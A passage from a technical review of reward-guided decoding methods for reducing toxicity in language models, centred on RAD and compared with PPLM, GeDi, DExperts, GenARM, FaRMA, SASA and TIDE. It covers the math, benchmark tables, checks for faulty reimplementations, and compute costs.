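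Deng and Raffel trained the scorer for five passes through the data in batches of 100 comments, or about 90,000 updates, with a learning rate of 10<sup>−5</sup> and a weight decay of 0.01. On one of the test sets, the scorer had a mean squared error of 0.0147, a typical error of about 0.12 on the scale from 0 to 1. For rough comparison, Troshin and colleagues calculated an error of 0.046 for predicting zero toxicity everywhere, using a selection of text beginnings from the same dataset. The scorer does much better, but its low error partly reflects how many of the comments are harmless.

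The published scorer matches the paper's description except that it has seven outputs, for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, identity attacks, insults, threats and sexually explicit text. RAD uses only the first output, toxicity.

The scorer predicts toxicity, so the program subtracts the prediction from 1 to get a reward. A text with a predicted toxicity of 0.2 has a reward of 0.8. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so adding β × (1 − toxicity) has the same effect as subtracting β × toxicity.

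### Generating a token

For each new token, the program goes through the following steps:

1. GPT-2 Large computes its logits, and the program keeps the k tokens with the highest ones. Deng and Raffel used k = 20 and k = 50.
2. The program appends each candidate to the prompt and the text generated so far, and the scorer rates each of the k resulting texts.
3. The program multiplies each reward by β and adds the product to the candidate's logit.
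4. Softmax converts the k new logits into probabilities, and the program samples one token and appends it to the text.
5. The program repeats the procedure until it samples the end-of-text token or reaches the length limit.

RAD samples the next token with probabilities $\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{z} + \beta\boldsymbol{\rho})$, where $\mathbf{z}$ contains the logits of the k candidates and $\boldsymbol{\rho}$ their rewards. Every other token has a probability of zero, so the reward can only shift probability among tokens that GPT-2 Large already ranks highly. If all 20 candidates continue an insult, RAD will still output one of them.

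An example with three candidates and β = 5 shows the arithmetic:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Probability without steering | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| Reward | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 5 × reward | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| New logit | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Probability with steering | 4% | 71% | 26% |

(The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.) GPT-2 Large gives A the highest probability, but A's low reward makes it the least likely choice after steering. C was the least likely before steering and is now about seven times as likely as A. B has a higher logit and a higher reward than C, so steering raises the odds of B over C from about 1.6 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1.

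With β = 50 and the same rewards, B would have a probability of 99.6%. Real runs at β = 50 still produce varied text, which suggests that the candidates' rewards are nearly equal at most steps. After a harmless sentence, one more ordinary word hardly changes the predicted toxicity. At β = 50, a reward difference of 0.01 changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of only 1.6, while a difference of 0.2 changes them by a factor of about 22,000. Strong steering can therefore have little effect on most word choices and still make a slur far less likely when one is among the candidates.

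### Reusing the scorer's earlier work

RAD scores 20 candidates for every token, each together with the whole preceding text. It avoids most of the computation this would otherwise require by using a scorer that processes text only from left to right.

GPT-2 models are transformers, a type of neural network that computes a set of internal activations for each token. In a left-to-right transformer, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Appending a token leaves the earlier activations unchanged, so the program can store them and run the scorer on just the new token. In a scorer that reads in both directions, a new token can change the activations of every other token, so the program has to process the whole text again.

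Suppose the program generates $m$ tokens. Without stored activations, the scorer processes $t$ tokens for each of the $k$ candidates at step $t$, or $km(m+1)/2$ in total, not counting the prompt. Storing activations reduces this total to $km$. With 20 candidates, the total falls from 4,200 to 400 for 20 new tokens, and from about 10 million to 20,000 for 1,000 new tokens.

The stored activations take up GPU memory, and Deng and Raffel note that copying them for each candidate slows generation. The scorer still has to process k tokens per step, although Troshin and colleagues built a version that processes only one.

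Reusing stored activations is easiest when both models split text into tokens the same way, as GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large do. If their tokenisers differ, adding text can change how the scorer's tokeniser splits the words just before it, so the stored activations no longer match. The reimplementation of *RAD* in IBM's steering toolkit avoids this by converting every candidate back to plain text and scoring it from the beginning. This works with any pair of models but repeats computation that reuse would avoid.

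### Turning up the steering strength

Deng and Raffel tested RAD on the 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the DExperts experiment and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. Every combination of β and k therefore produced 250,000 continuations. Perspective scored them in May and June 2023, and GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, provided the perplexities. With k = 20, the results were as follows:

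| β | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.384 | 0.257 | 11.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.265 | 0.076 | 12.54 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.232 | 0.042 | 12.57 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.211 | 0.026 | 12.69 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 0.014 | 13.06 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.005 | 13.70 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.114 | 0.002 | 15.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
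| 300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 19.97 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The unsteered toxicity is lower than the 0.527 Liu and colleagues reported for the same model because Google had since changed Perspective. Deng and Raffel rescored the outputs of most earlier methods with the 2023 version, so most of the toxicity figures in their comparison are on the same scale.

Most of the benefit came by β = 50, where 140 of the 10,000 prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, compared with 2,570 without steering. Perplexity rose by only about half a point between β = 10 and β = 50. Going from β = 100 to β = 300 was much less attractive, because it removed toxic continuations for only about 40 more prompts but raised perplexity by 46% and made the text more repetitive.

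Troshin and colleagues also measured how much RAD's text differed from GPT-2 Large's, using MAUVE, a score that compares two collections of text and approaches 1 when they are alike. The score was 0.96 at β = 10 and 0.93 at β = 100, but fell to 0.69 at β = 300.

The averages are a poor guide to the hardest prompts. In one of Troshin and colleagues' examples, the prompt describes text messages from a woman's attacker and breaks off as he begins a threat. They used a faster scorer trained to imitate RAD's. The most toxic of 25 continuations scored 0.86 at β = 10 and 0.89 at β = 50, where it was still a death threat. The score fell to 0.47 at β = 100 and 0.24 at β = 300.

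### How k distorts comparisons of fluency

The number of candidates, k, has a large effect on perplexity even at the same steering strength. At β = 10, raising k from 20 to 50 increased perplexity by about a third, from 12.54 to 16.86, while average maximum toxicity barely changed, from 0.265 to 0.267. A larger k admits less likely words, and GPT-2 XL also assigns them low probabilities, so the higher perplexity is partly due to sampling these words rather than to steering damaging the text. The text also became more varied, with distinct-2 rising from 0.81 to 0.84.

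It is hard to say how much RAD reduces fluency, because the unsteered row of the table probably used a different sampling method. Deng and Raffel's perplexity of 11.31 for unsteered GPT-2 Large matches the figure in *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), which describes a way of retraining the model. Liu and colleagues had earlier measured 25.45 for the same model, using nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. *Quark* describes the same threshold, and its toxicity and diversity scores for the unsteered model agree with those of Liu and colleagues, so the difference in perplexity is puzzling. The 11.31 may come from a narrower sampling setting, since Troshin and colleagues measured a similar value, 11.73, with k = 20 and weak steering.

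The safest way to measure how much steering reduces fluency is to generate a new baseline with β = 0 and the same k. Comparisons between methods also need matching decoding settings. RAD's perplexity of 13.06 at β = 50 isn't directly comparable to DExperts' 32.41, because DExperts used nucleus sampling, with which GPT-2 Large already scored 25.45 before any steering. When Troshin and colleagues reran DExperts with k = 20 on 1,000 prompts, their faster version of RAD still offered a better balance of toxicity and fluency. RAD's advantage therefore seems real, though smaller than the published perplexities suggest.

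A larger k can also make steering more effective when the desired text is unlikely. Deng and Raffel trained a second scorer on product and film reviews and used it to steer negative prompts towards positive endings. At β = 50, 51% of continuations were positive with k = 20 and 62% with k = 50. A larger k didn't help with the non-toxic prompts, presumably because the top 20 tokens nearly always include a harmless one. Toxic prompts may behave more like the negative prompts, because Xu and colleagues found toxic tokens among the most likely ones after such prompts.

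### Steering LLaMA with the same scorer

Deng and Raffel then used the same scorer to steer Meta's LLaMA models without any further training. The largest, with 65 billion parameters, is more than 500 times the size of the scorer. The prompts were the same, and k was again 20. The table shows the toxic rate:

| Base model | Unsteered | β = 50 | β = 100 | β = 200 | β = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
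| GPT-2 Large | 0.257 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.002 | not tested |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.212 | 0.097 | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.204 | 0.103 | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| LLaMA 33B | 0.210 | 0.109 | 0.076 | 0.050 | 0.019 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.215 | 0.108 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.019 |

Steering worked on all four LLaMA models, but much less well than on GPT-2 Large. At β = 50, it cut the toxic rate by about half on the LLaMA models and by 95% on GPT-2 Large. The size of the LLaMA model made little difference.

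Increasing β to 500 brought the toxic rate close to GPT-2 Large's at β = 50 but reduced text quality. For LLaMA 7B, perplexity rose from 12.93 to 29.97 and distinct-2 fell from 0.81 to 0.69. For LLaMA 65B, perplexity rose from 10.42 to 28.64. At β = 200, perplexity was still below 18 for every model, but about 5% of prompts led to a toxic continuation.

Deng and Raffel suspect that tokenisation is responsible. LLaMA splits text into different pieces from GPT-2, so a candidate token may give the scorer a combination of word fragments that was rare or absent in its training data, which may distort the score. They recommend building the scorer from a small model in the same family as the base model.

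Troshin and colleagues did this for Llama 2, with a scorer based on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that uses the same tokeniser. At β = 50, the toxic rate was 0.010 for the 7B model and 0.012 for the 13B model, about the same as for GPT-2 Large. This fits the tokeniser explanation but does not prove it, because the new scorer was also nine times as large and the base models were different. A direct test would be to steer one base model with two scorers that differ only in their tokenisers.

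### Recognising a faulty run

When Troshin and colleagues repeated Deng and Raffel's experiment with k = 20, their average maximum toxicity was within 0.001 of the original at all seven steering strengths, and their perplexities were about one point lower. A larger difference in toxicity in a new run points to a mistake in the program or a change in the toxicity detector.

The original measurement will be impossible to repeat once the Perspective API closes at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes Perspective as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, but the company stopped considering requests for access or higher quotas in February. At one request per second, scoring the 250,000 continuations for a single setting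 takes almost three days.

A replacement is available in the form of a toxicity classifier with public weights, built on the language model RoBERTa. Troshin and colleagues used it to score RAD's output as well, and their results can serve as reference values for GPT-2 Large with k = 20:

| β | Average maximum toxicity (RoBERTa) | Toxic rate (RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.242 | 0.223 |
| 50 | 0.118 | 0.097 |
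| 100 | 0.072 | 0.052 |
| 300 | 0.027 | 0.011 |

These toxic rates are several times higher than Perspective's for the same settings, so the two scales are not interchangeable.

Several common mistakes produce recognisable symptoms:

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| With β = 0 and the same random seed, the text differs from ordinary top-k sampling | The program uses a different candidate set or other sampling settings |
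| Toxicity rises as β increases | The reward has the wrong sign |
| Toxicity hardly changes at any β | The scorer's weights did not load, or the program reads the wrong output |
| The toxic rate at β = 50 is near 0.1 on Perspective's scale, as with LLaMA | The scorer and the base model use different tokenisers |
| Toxicity is right, but perplexity at β = 50 is about 15 or 18 | k is 40 or 50 instead of 20 |
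| Moderate values of β already produce strange or repetitive text | The program rescales the rewards |
| The scorer takes longer for each new token | The program does not reuse stored activations |

Sign errors are easy to make because some scorers measure toxicity and others measure quality. IBM's code inverts the score of the published toxicity scorer but treats higher scores as better for any other classifier a user loads. Loading a different toxicity classifier could therefore steer GPT-2 Large towards toxic text.

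The same code turns off the check that every weight in the published file has a place in the network. If the weight names do not match, the output layer can keep its random starting values without an error, and the rewards will be meaningless. Scoring an obvious insult and a neutral sentence before generating any text will usually reveal both problems.

A demonstration in IBM's *RAD* documentation can serve as another quick check. GPT-2 Large continues a prompt in which someone throws the narrator to the ground and speaks. The continuation is full of slurs at β = 0 and contains none at β = 50. But the demonstration uses a temperature of 0.6, nucleus sampling and a repetition penalty, so its settings will not reproduce the published figures.

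Rescaling is harder to notice because toxicity still falls. At every step, IBM's code stretches the scores so that the best candidate gets a reward of 1 and the worst gets 0, however small the original difference. Suppose the tokens from the earlier example, with logits 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, are all harmless and have rewards of 0.988, 0.989 and 0.990. With β = 50, the original method gives them probabilities of 49%, 31% and 20%, almost the same as without steering. After rescaling, the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the program chooses the third token practically every time. The β values from Deng and Raffel's experiments are therefore far too high for this version, and anyone who uses it has to find a new range.

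## Choosing a scorer and counting its cost

For each new token, RAD runs GPT-2 Large once and its scorer 20 times. Although the scorer is small, its 20 runs together take more computation than the single run of GPT-2 Large. Other scorers avoid most of this computation, need less training, or use the base model's activations.

### Gradients from a classifier

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto et al., 2019) introduced PPLM, the oldest of the methods compared here. PPLM steers the base model by editing its activations. Each layer of a transformer stores a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token, and the model uses these to predict the next token. PPLM adds a small classifier that takes the model's last hidden layer as input and estimates the probability that the text has a wanted attribute $a$, such as being non-toxic.

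Backpropagation, the procedure behind neural network training, then shows how a small change in each stored number would affect that probability. If $H$ stands for all the stored keys and values and $\Delta H$ for the edit, which starts at zero, each update is

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H+\Delta H)}{\|\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H+\Delta H)\|^{\gamma}}$$

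where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ sets how far the length of the gradient affects the step. The program makes 3 to 10 updates per token, recomputes the logits from $H+\Delta H$ and samples.

Following the classifier alone soon produces unrealistic text that the classifier still scores well. To guard against this, PPLM adds a small penalty to the update for KL divergence from the unedited model. It also samples from a weighted geometric mean of the edited and unedited distributions, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the edited one.

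PPLM's main attraction is that its classifier can be tiny. For GPT-2 Medium, Dathathri and colleagues used about 1,000 trained parameters per attribute, and a list of topic words worked without any training. But a classifier trained on one model's activations does not fit another model, so Liu and colleagues retrained it for GPT-2 Large. Each update also requires a backward pass through the whole base model, which makes PPLM very slow. That slowness is hard to justify for detoxification, because PPLM left the toxic rate almost unchanged in Liu and colleagues' test.

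### Comparing two kinds of text

An ordinary classifier has to run once for each candidate token. A language model gives a probability for every token in a single run, and Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, used this to build a faster scorer. They trained GPT-2 Medium on labelled text with the label placed at the front. When the program supplies the wanted label $c$, the model imitates wanted text, and when it supplies the opposite label $\bar c$, the model imitates unwanted text. Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into the probability that the text so far, $s$, plus a candidate $v$ belongs to the wanted class:

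$$P(c \mid sv) = \frac{P(c)\,P(sv \mid c)}{P(c)\,P(sv \mid c) + P(\bar c)\,P(sv \mid \bar c)}$$

The steered distribution is then

$$\pi(v \mid s) \propto p(v \mid s)\,P(c \mid sv)^{\omega}$$

This is the same as adding $\omega \log P(c \mid sv)$ to each logit, so the reward is the logarithm of the class probability and $\omega$ is the steering strength. GeDi also discards some candidates with low class probabilities. Because language models trained only to predict text tend to be weaker classifiers, Krause and colleagues added a classification loss to the usual training loss.

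DExperts uses two separate models, an expert trained on non-toxic comments and an anti-expert trained on toxic ones. With logits $\mathbf{z}$ from the base model, $\mathbf{z}^+$ from the expert and $\mathbf{z}^-$ from the anti-expert, the program samples from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathbf{z} + \alpha(\mathbf{z}^+ - \mathbf{z}^-)\big)$$

The reward for a token is in effect $\log(P^+/P^-)$, the logarithm of how much more likely the token is in non-toxic comments than in toxic ones. Liu and colleagues set the steering strength, $\alpha$, to 2.

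GeDi judges the whole text, while DExperts compares only the next token. Suppose a candidate is four times as likely in toxic text as in non-toxic text, another candidate is equally likely in both, and both strengths are 2. DExperts always divides the odds of the first candidate against the second by 16. In the formula above, the effect depends on what came before. If the odds that the text so far is non-toxic are even, GeDi cuts the candidate's relative odds to 16% of their former value. If they are 99 to 1, it cuts them only to 94%, because one suspicious word hardly changes the overall verdict. (In practice, GeDi also scales the evidence by the length of the text, which changes these numbers.)

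Comparing two models cancels out what they have in common. Both of DExperts' auxiliary models have learned to write like people in comment sections, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that style. Generating directly from the non-toxic expert reduced average maximum toxicity only from 0.527 to 0.485, but steering GPT-2 Large with the pair reduced it to 0.314 and produced more fluent text. Krause and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on film reviews tended to turn other subjects into film reviews when it generated text itself, but could change a text's tone without changing its subject when used as a scorer.

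The auxiliary models can be small. DExperts reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.302 with experts built from GPT-2 Small and 0.314 with experts built from GPT-2 Large, but perplexity was higher with the small experts (38.20 versus 32.41). Developers without non-toxic examples can use the base model in place of the expert. This still reduced toxicity to 0.352, but perplexity rose to 52.02 and the text became more repetitive.

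### One run for every candidate

RAD's scorer could also rate all candidates in one run if its last layer had a different form. Troshin and colleagues built such a version, which calculates the reward as

$$\hat r(v \mid s) = \langle h(s), w\rangle + \langle h(s), W e(v)\rangle$$

Here $h(s)$ is a list of 768 numbers that the network computes from the text so far, $e(v)$ is a fixed list of numbers for token $v$, and the vector $w$ and matrix $W$ contain trained weights. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The first term rates the text so far, and the second estimates how much the candidate would change that rating. The network runs once to produce $h(s)$, and scoring each candidate then takes little arithmetic.

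This limits the rewards that the single-run scorer can represent. Its rewards form a table with one row for every possible text so far and one column for each of the 50,257 tokens. Every row is a weighted sum of the same 768 basic rows, so the table has a rank of at most 768. RAD's original scorer has no such limit because it runs each candidate token through all of its layers together with the preceding text.

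Troshin and colleagues give an example of a rule that exceeds the limit. A list pairs first names with surnames, and each first name is acceptable only with its own surname. Part of the table is known and the rest is not:

| | Surname 1 | Surname 2 | Surname 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name 1 | 1 | ? | ? |
| First name 2 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| First name 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Whatever numbers replace the question marks, no row is a weighted sum of the other two. A list of $n$ names therefore needs $n$ basic rows, so a scorer limited to 768 cannot represent a list of 1,000 exactly. It might still approximate the rule, but the limit could be a problem for tasks where the same word is fine after one phrase and forbidden after another, such as filtering to protect particular people's names.

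Toxicity training does not seem to require the extra capacity. Troshin and colleagues used RAD's original scorer to score every possible next token after random beginnings of comments, and the resulting table of scores tended to have a rank below 768. They also estimate that a table of rank below 256 could fit the Jigsaw training labels with a mean squared error of 0.001.

The low rank of the label table is weaker evidence than it looks. Most long beginnings occur only once in the data, so their rows contain a single known entry, and a table with one known entry per row can always be filled in to have a rank of 1. The low rank therefore partly reflects missing data about context, and whether a word is insulting can still depend heavily on the words before it.

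The steering results are more convincing. A single-run scorer trained to imitate RAD's published scorer achieved about the same balance of toxicity and fluency. A single-run scorer trained directly on the comment labels produced slightly less fluent text at low toxicity. Troshin and colleagues suggest that imitation is easier because the original scorer has already averaged the conflicting labels of comments that begin the same way. They also trained the second term of the formula to stay near zero for randomly chosen tokens, which improved fluency. For detoxifying GPT-2 Large, there is little reason to run a scorer 20 times when a single run works about as well.

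### Token rewards from preference pairs

Toxicity labels are not available for every kind of harm. Developers often have pairs of responses instead, with a note of which one people preferred. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, showed how to learn token-level rewards from such pairs. Their scorer is itself a language model, $\pi_r$, and the reward of a response is the sum of its log-probabilities:

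$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training puts this sum into the Bradley–Terry loss, which raises the total for the preferred response $y_w$ relative to the rejected one $y_l$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta_r \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \beta_r \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big)$$

where $\beta_r$ is a constant that scales the difference. The people who label the data judge only complete responses, but the model has to divide each total among the tokens. During generation, one run of the scorer gives a reward for every possible next token, and the program samples from

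$$\pi(v \mid x,s) \propto p(v \mid x,s)\,\pi_r(v \mid x,s)^{\beta}$$

(The original formula has an exponent of 1/β because β there is the weight of the KL penalty.) This resembles DExperts without the anti-expert, except that the contrast between good and bad text enters during training.

Requiring the reward to be a log-probability may look restrictive, but it isn't for complete responses. For any reward $r$, the function

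$$\hat r(x,y) = \log \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

is a log-probability and differs from $r$ only by an amount that is the same for all responses to a prompt. Such a constant does not affect the target distribution. The proof does not make the sampling exact, though. The exact next-token rule would also average over what the base model might write after each candidate, and GenARM leaves that average out.

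In a test of helpful and harmless dialogue, with GPT-4 as the judge and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the base model, GenARM beat ARGS on 65% of prompts and lost on 26%. ARGS applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. Against a model retrained with DPO, GenARM won on 48% of prompts and lost on 45%. When a 7-billion-parameter scorer steered a 70-billion-parameter model, it closed more than 70% of the gap between that model and its DPO-trained version. Xu and colleagues also trained separate scorers for helpfulness and harmlessness, so that an operator could change the balance between them without retraining.

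FaRMA has a similar architecture but a different idea of what an unfinished text is worth. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, trained its scorer in alternating stages. One stage uses the Bradley–Terry loss on complete responses. The other pushes the score of each unfinished text towards the score of its best one-token extension:

$$V(y_{1:i} \mid x) = \max_{y_{i+1}} V(y_{1:i+1} \mid x)$$

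If this holds at every position, the score of an unfinished text equals the reward of its best possible ending. Checking the maximum over the whole vocabulary takes one run, which makes this kind of training practical.

Rashid and colleagues argue that the mean reward, which Controlled Decoding predicts, can steer a model away from the best response. In their example, the base model can continue from two partial responses. Completions of the first earn a reward of 6 half the time and −6 the other half, while completions of the second always earn 4. The mean rewards are 0 and 4, so Controlled Decoding favours the second, although only the first can lead to the best response. FaRMA scores them 6 and 4, so it favours the first.

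FaRMA's ranking is not obviously better for preventing harm. The exact score from the target distribution, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]$, approaches the mean reward when β is small and the maximum when β is large. In this example, it favours the reliable beginning when β is below about 0.34 and the risky one when β is higher. Scoring by the best ending makes sense if strong steering will reliably find that ending. If steering fails, a beginning that leads to a terrible response half the time is a poor choice. Rashid and colleagues object in principle to scores that depend on the base model, but the scores in any method that aims for the target distribution have to depend on what the base model is likely to write.

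On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, FaRMA needed about 53 scorer runs per response, while ARGS, PARGS and Controlled Decoding needed 584 to 603. It generated 100 summaries in 5 minutes, while the other three took 29 to 32 minutes. Its average reward was 2.05, compared with 1.15 to 1.56 for the slower methods and 2.08 for DPO, with standard errors of 0.15 to 0.19. Neither the FaRMA nor the GenARM experiments measured toxicity with GPT-2 Large, so it is unclear how either method would compare with RAD on that task.

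### A direction in the base model's activations

The base model's own activations may already distinguish toxic from non-toxic text. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA), which uses these activations to score candidates without a second network.

They ran about two million Jigsaw comments through the base model and kept its activations for the last token of each comment. They then calculated the average for non-toxic comments, $\mu_1$, the average for toxic comments, $\mu_2$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the activations vary around these averages. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the best boundary between them is flat, and its direction and midpoint are

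$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}$$

No gradient training is necessary. For each candidate token, SASA computes the activations $g(sv)$ of the text with that token appended and measures how far they lie on the non-toxic side of the boundary:

$$m(v) = \frac{w^{\top}\big(g(sv)-b\big)}{\|w\|}$$

A softmax turns these margins into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The program multiplies them by β and adds them to the logits. Ko and colleagues prove that this gives the best trade-off between the rescaled margin and the KL divergence for a single token. As with Controlled Decoding, being optimal for a single token does not make the method optimal for whole responses.

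Because of the extra softmax, the same β can have very different effects depending on the number of candidates. Suppose β is 50 and one candidate's margin is one unit higher than the others, which are all equal. With 10 candidates, steering multiplies its odds against each of the others by about 1,500. With 100 candidates, the factor is only 2.3. Values of β for SASA and RAD are therefore not comparable, even though the formulas look alike.

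Ko and colleagues emphasise that SASA reached lower toxicity than RAD, but RAD did better at similar fluency with GPT-2 Large on non-toxic prompts. RAD had an average maximum toxicity of 0.114 at a perplexity of 10.05, while SASA had 0.191 at 10.16. SASA did better with Llama 2 7B on challenging prompts, where its strongest setting gave 0.426 at a perplexity of 7.20 and RAD's gave 0.481 at 7.33. When Saglam and Kalogerias ran SASA at a low temperature, it had almost no effect on GPT-2 Large.

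SASA is appealing when there is no room for a second model or no suitable one exists. It still needs labelled examples, and $w$ and $b$ must be recalculated for every base model.

### Searching with a black-box score

TIDE, the method from Saglam and Kalogerias that adjusts the prompt's embeddings, needs only a toxicity score for finished text and no knowledge of how the scorer works. Let $X$ be the matrix of prompt embeddings and $\Phi(X)$ the toxicity of the completion that the base model writes from it. The program cannot calculate the gradient of $\Phi$, so it estimates one from $N$ random changes:

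$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

Each $U_i$ is a matrix of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and $\mu$ sets the size of the change. If a change makes the completion more toxic, its direction gets a positive weight in the average, and the program later moves the opposite way. For GPT-2 Large, Saglam and Kalogerias used $N = 8$ and $\mu = 0.1$. The program repeats the following steps up to ten times:

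1. The base model completes the current prompt and eight noisy versions of it, and the scorer rates all nine completions.
2. The program calculates $g$ and rescales it to length 1, so that every step has the same size.
3. It subtracts $1.5\,g$ from the embeddings.
4. If the cosine similarity between the new and original embeddings is below 0.2, it moves the new ones back to that limit.
5. It stops if the new completion has a toxicity score below 0.5.

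Saglam and Kalogerias describe the steering as near-optimal, but that claim depends on assumptions about how smoothly toxicity changes with the embeddings, which they acknowledge they cannot check. The gradient estimate is also very rough. A 12-token prompt for GPT-2 Large has 12 × 1,280 = 15,360 embedding values, and eight random directions cover very little of that space. Even for a perfectly linear function, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients would be only about $\sqrt{8/15360} \approx 0.02$, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

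Part of TIDE's success may therefore come from retrying until a completion passes. Comparing it with random steps of the same length, under the same stopping rule, would show how much the gradient estimate contributes.

### Counting the computation

Deng and Raffel compare the compute used by steering methods in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. A transformer uses about two FLOPs per parameter for each token, and its parameter count, excluding embeddings, is roughly 12 × layers × width². GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and a width of 768, which gives 85 million parameters and 0.17 billion FLOPs (GFLOPs) per token.

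RAD's scorer uses 3.40 GFLOPs per generated token with 20 candidates. GPT-2 Large uses 1.42 on its own, so the total of 4.81 is 3.4 times the unsteered compute. LLaMA 65B uses 128.85 GFLOPs, so the same scorer adds only 3%.

The table gives the total compute relative to the unsteered model. Deng and Raffel calculated the figures for RAD with 20 candidates, GeDi, DExperts with large experts, and PPLM with one update. The other figures follow from the same formula.

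| Method | Extra work per token | GPT-2 Large | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM, one update | One forward and one backward pass of the base model | 4.0× | 4.0× |
| PPLM, ten updates | Ten forward and ten backward passes of the base model | 31× | 31× |
| GeDi | Two runs of GPT-2 Medium | 1.9× | 1.01× |
| DExperts, large experts | Two runs of GPT-2 Large | 3.0× | 1.02× |
| DExperts, small experts | Two runs of GPT-2 Small | 1.2× | 1.00× |
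| RAD, 20 candidates | 20 runs of GPT-2 Small | 3.4× | 1.03× |
| RAD, 50 candidates | 50 runs of GPT-2 Small | 7.0× | 1.07× |
| RAD, single-run scorer | One run of GPT-2 Small | 1.1× | 1.00× |

A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so each PPLM update takes as much as three forward passes. The 4.0× figure assumes one update per token, but Dathathri and colleagues use at least three, which would raise it to 10×. PPLM is also the only method in the table whose relative overhead does not shrink as the base model grows.

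DExperts appears to need a lot of compute in Deng and Raffel's comparison because they assumed large experts. With small experts, which reduced toxicity just as well, it needs much less compute than RAD with 20 candidates. This estimate leaves out the final layer, which produces 50,257 logits, but including it would raise the compute only from 1.2× to about 1.3×.

The 3% overhead for LLaMA 65B is also somewhat misleading. That figure is for the GPT-2-based scorer, which steered LLaMA much less effectively than it steered GPT-2 Large. A scorer built from TinyLlama would use about 44 GFLOPs for 20 candidates. This would increase the compute for a 65-billion-parameter model by about a third and more than quadruple it for a 7-billion-parameter model. A single-run version would add only about 17% to the 7-billion-parameter model's compute.

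SASA has no separate scorer, but it needs the base model's activations for every candidate. With 20 candidates, it takes about 20 base-model runs per token, whatever the size of the model. The run for the chosen candidate also provides the logits for the next token. GenARM takes about 2× the compute of the base model alone when the scorer is as large as the base model, and 1.1× with a 7-billion-parameter scorer and a 70-billion-parameter base model.

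The amount of computation TIDE needs depends on the prompt. On the challenging prompts, GPT-2 Large needed an average of 3.17 rounds of nine completions, or about 29 completions and as many calls to the toxicity scorer, to produce one acceptable completion. At a temperature of 1.0, Saglam and Kalogerias averaged the scores of eight completions for each toxicity estimate to reduce noise. The average number of rounds fell to 2.22, but the number of completions rose to about 160.

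### Memory and waiting time

FLOPs are a poor guide to how long a user waits. When a GPU generates a single response, reading the model's weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. Processing 20 candidates together can take little longer than processing one, because the GPU reads the weights only once. Steps that must run in sequence are a bigger source of delay. RAD's scorer cannot start until the base model has produced its candidates, whereas the auxiliary models in GeDi and DExperts need only the text so far and can run alongside the base model.

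Running time can differ substantially from the FLOP estimate. With GPT-2 XL as the base model, Krause and colleagues measured 0.060 seconds per token without steering, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM at ten updates. GeDi took 1.6 times as long as the base model, close to the 1.4 times predicted by the FLOP formula. PPLM took 52 times as long, well above the predicted 31 times.

In the GenARM study, ARGS took 7.74 seconds to generate 128 tokens, only slightly longer than GenARM's 7.28, even though ARGS scores several candidates at each step. Transfer-Q, which writes a 20-token continuation for each of ten candidates before choosing one, took 130.53 seconds. But in Rashid and colleagues' experiment, the single-run scorer was about six times as fast as ARGS. How well a program batches its candidates may matter as much as the choice of scorer.

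Ko and colleagues measured both time and memory for complete test runs:

| | GPT-2 Large: time | GPT-2 Large: memory | Llama 2 7B: time | Llama 2 7B: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2.1 hours | 3.1 GB | 2.9 hours | 15.5 GB |
| RAD | 5.5 hours | 4.3 GB | 5.6 hours | 16.7 GB |
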